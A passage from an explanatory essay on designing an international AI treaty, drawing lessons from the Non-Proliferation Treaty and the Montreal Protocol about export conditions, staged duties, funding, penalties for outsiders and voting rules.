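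A vote helps only if it covers the rules that matter in practice. Non-weapon states can vote at conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but nuclear suppliers decided outside those conferences what those states could buy. Members of an AI treaty could face the same problem if the treaty set safety duties while the United States kept setting export conditions for chips on its own. To prevent this, the treaty would have to list the conditions suppliers may impose and require a vote of all parties to add another.

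Staged duties and money work best together. The extra ten years under the Montreal Protocol would have helped less if factories had still lacked the money to change when that time ran out. For AI, a country might get five years to set up a regulator, and its duty to license data centres might begin only after a common fund had paid for the staff and testing equipment. Frontier states would object that a dangerous data centre could open in the meantime, so the delay could exclude sites large enough for frontier training.

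Penalties for outsiders are effective in several of these cases, but they differ in how a state can escape them. Under the Montreal Protocol, a non-party could keep trading if it met the same limits as parties. India escaped the nuclear suppliers' conditions because powerful governments wanted it as a partner. A non-frontier state without such support should prefer a published test of conduct, with a deadline for the decision and an independent appeal.

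The ozone treaty's double majority would need changes to work for AI. Its group of richer countries has dozens of members, so no single one can block a decision. If an AI treaty put only the United States and China in the equivalent group, a majority would require both votes, giving each a veto. Negotiators could widen the group to include every state that makes essential chip equipment or hosts very large data centres. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the Emirates could then together outvote the two frontier states, so the United States and China would probably refuse.
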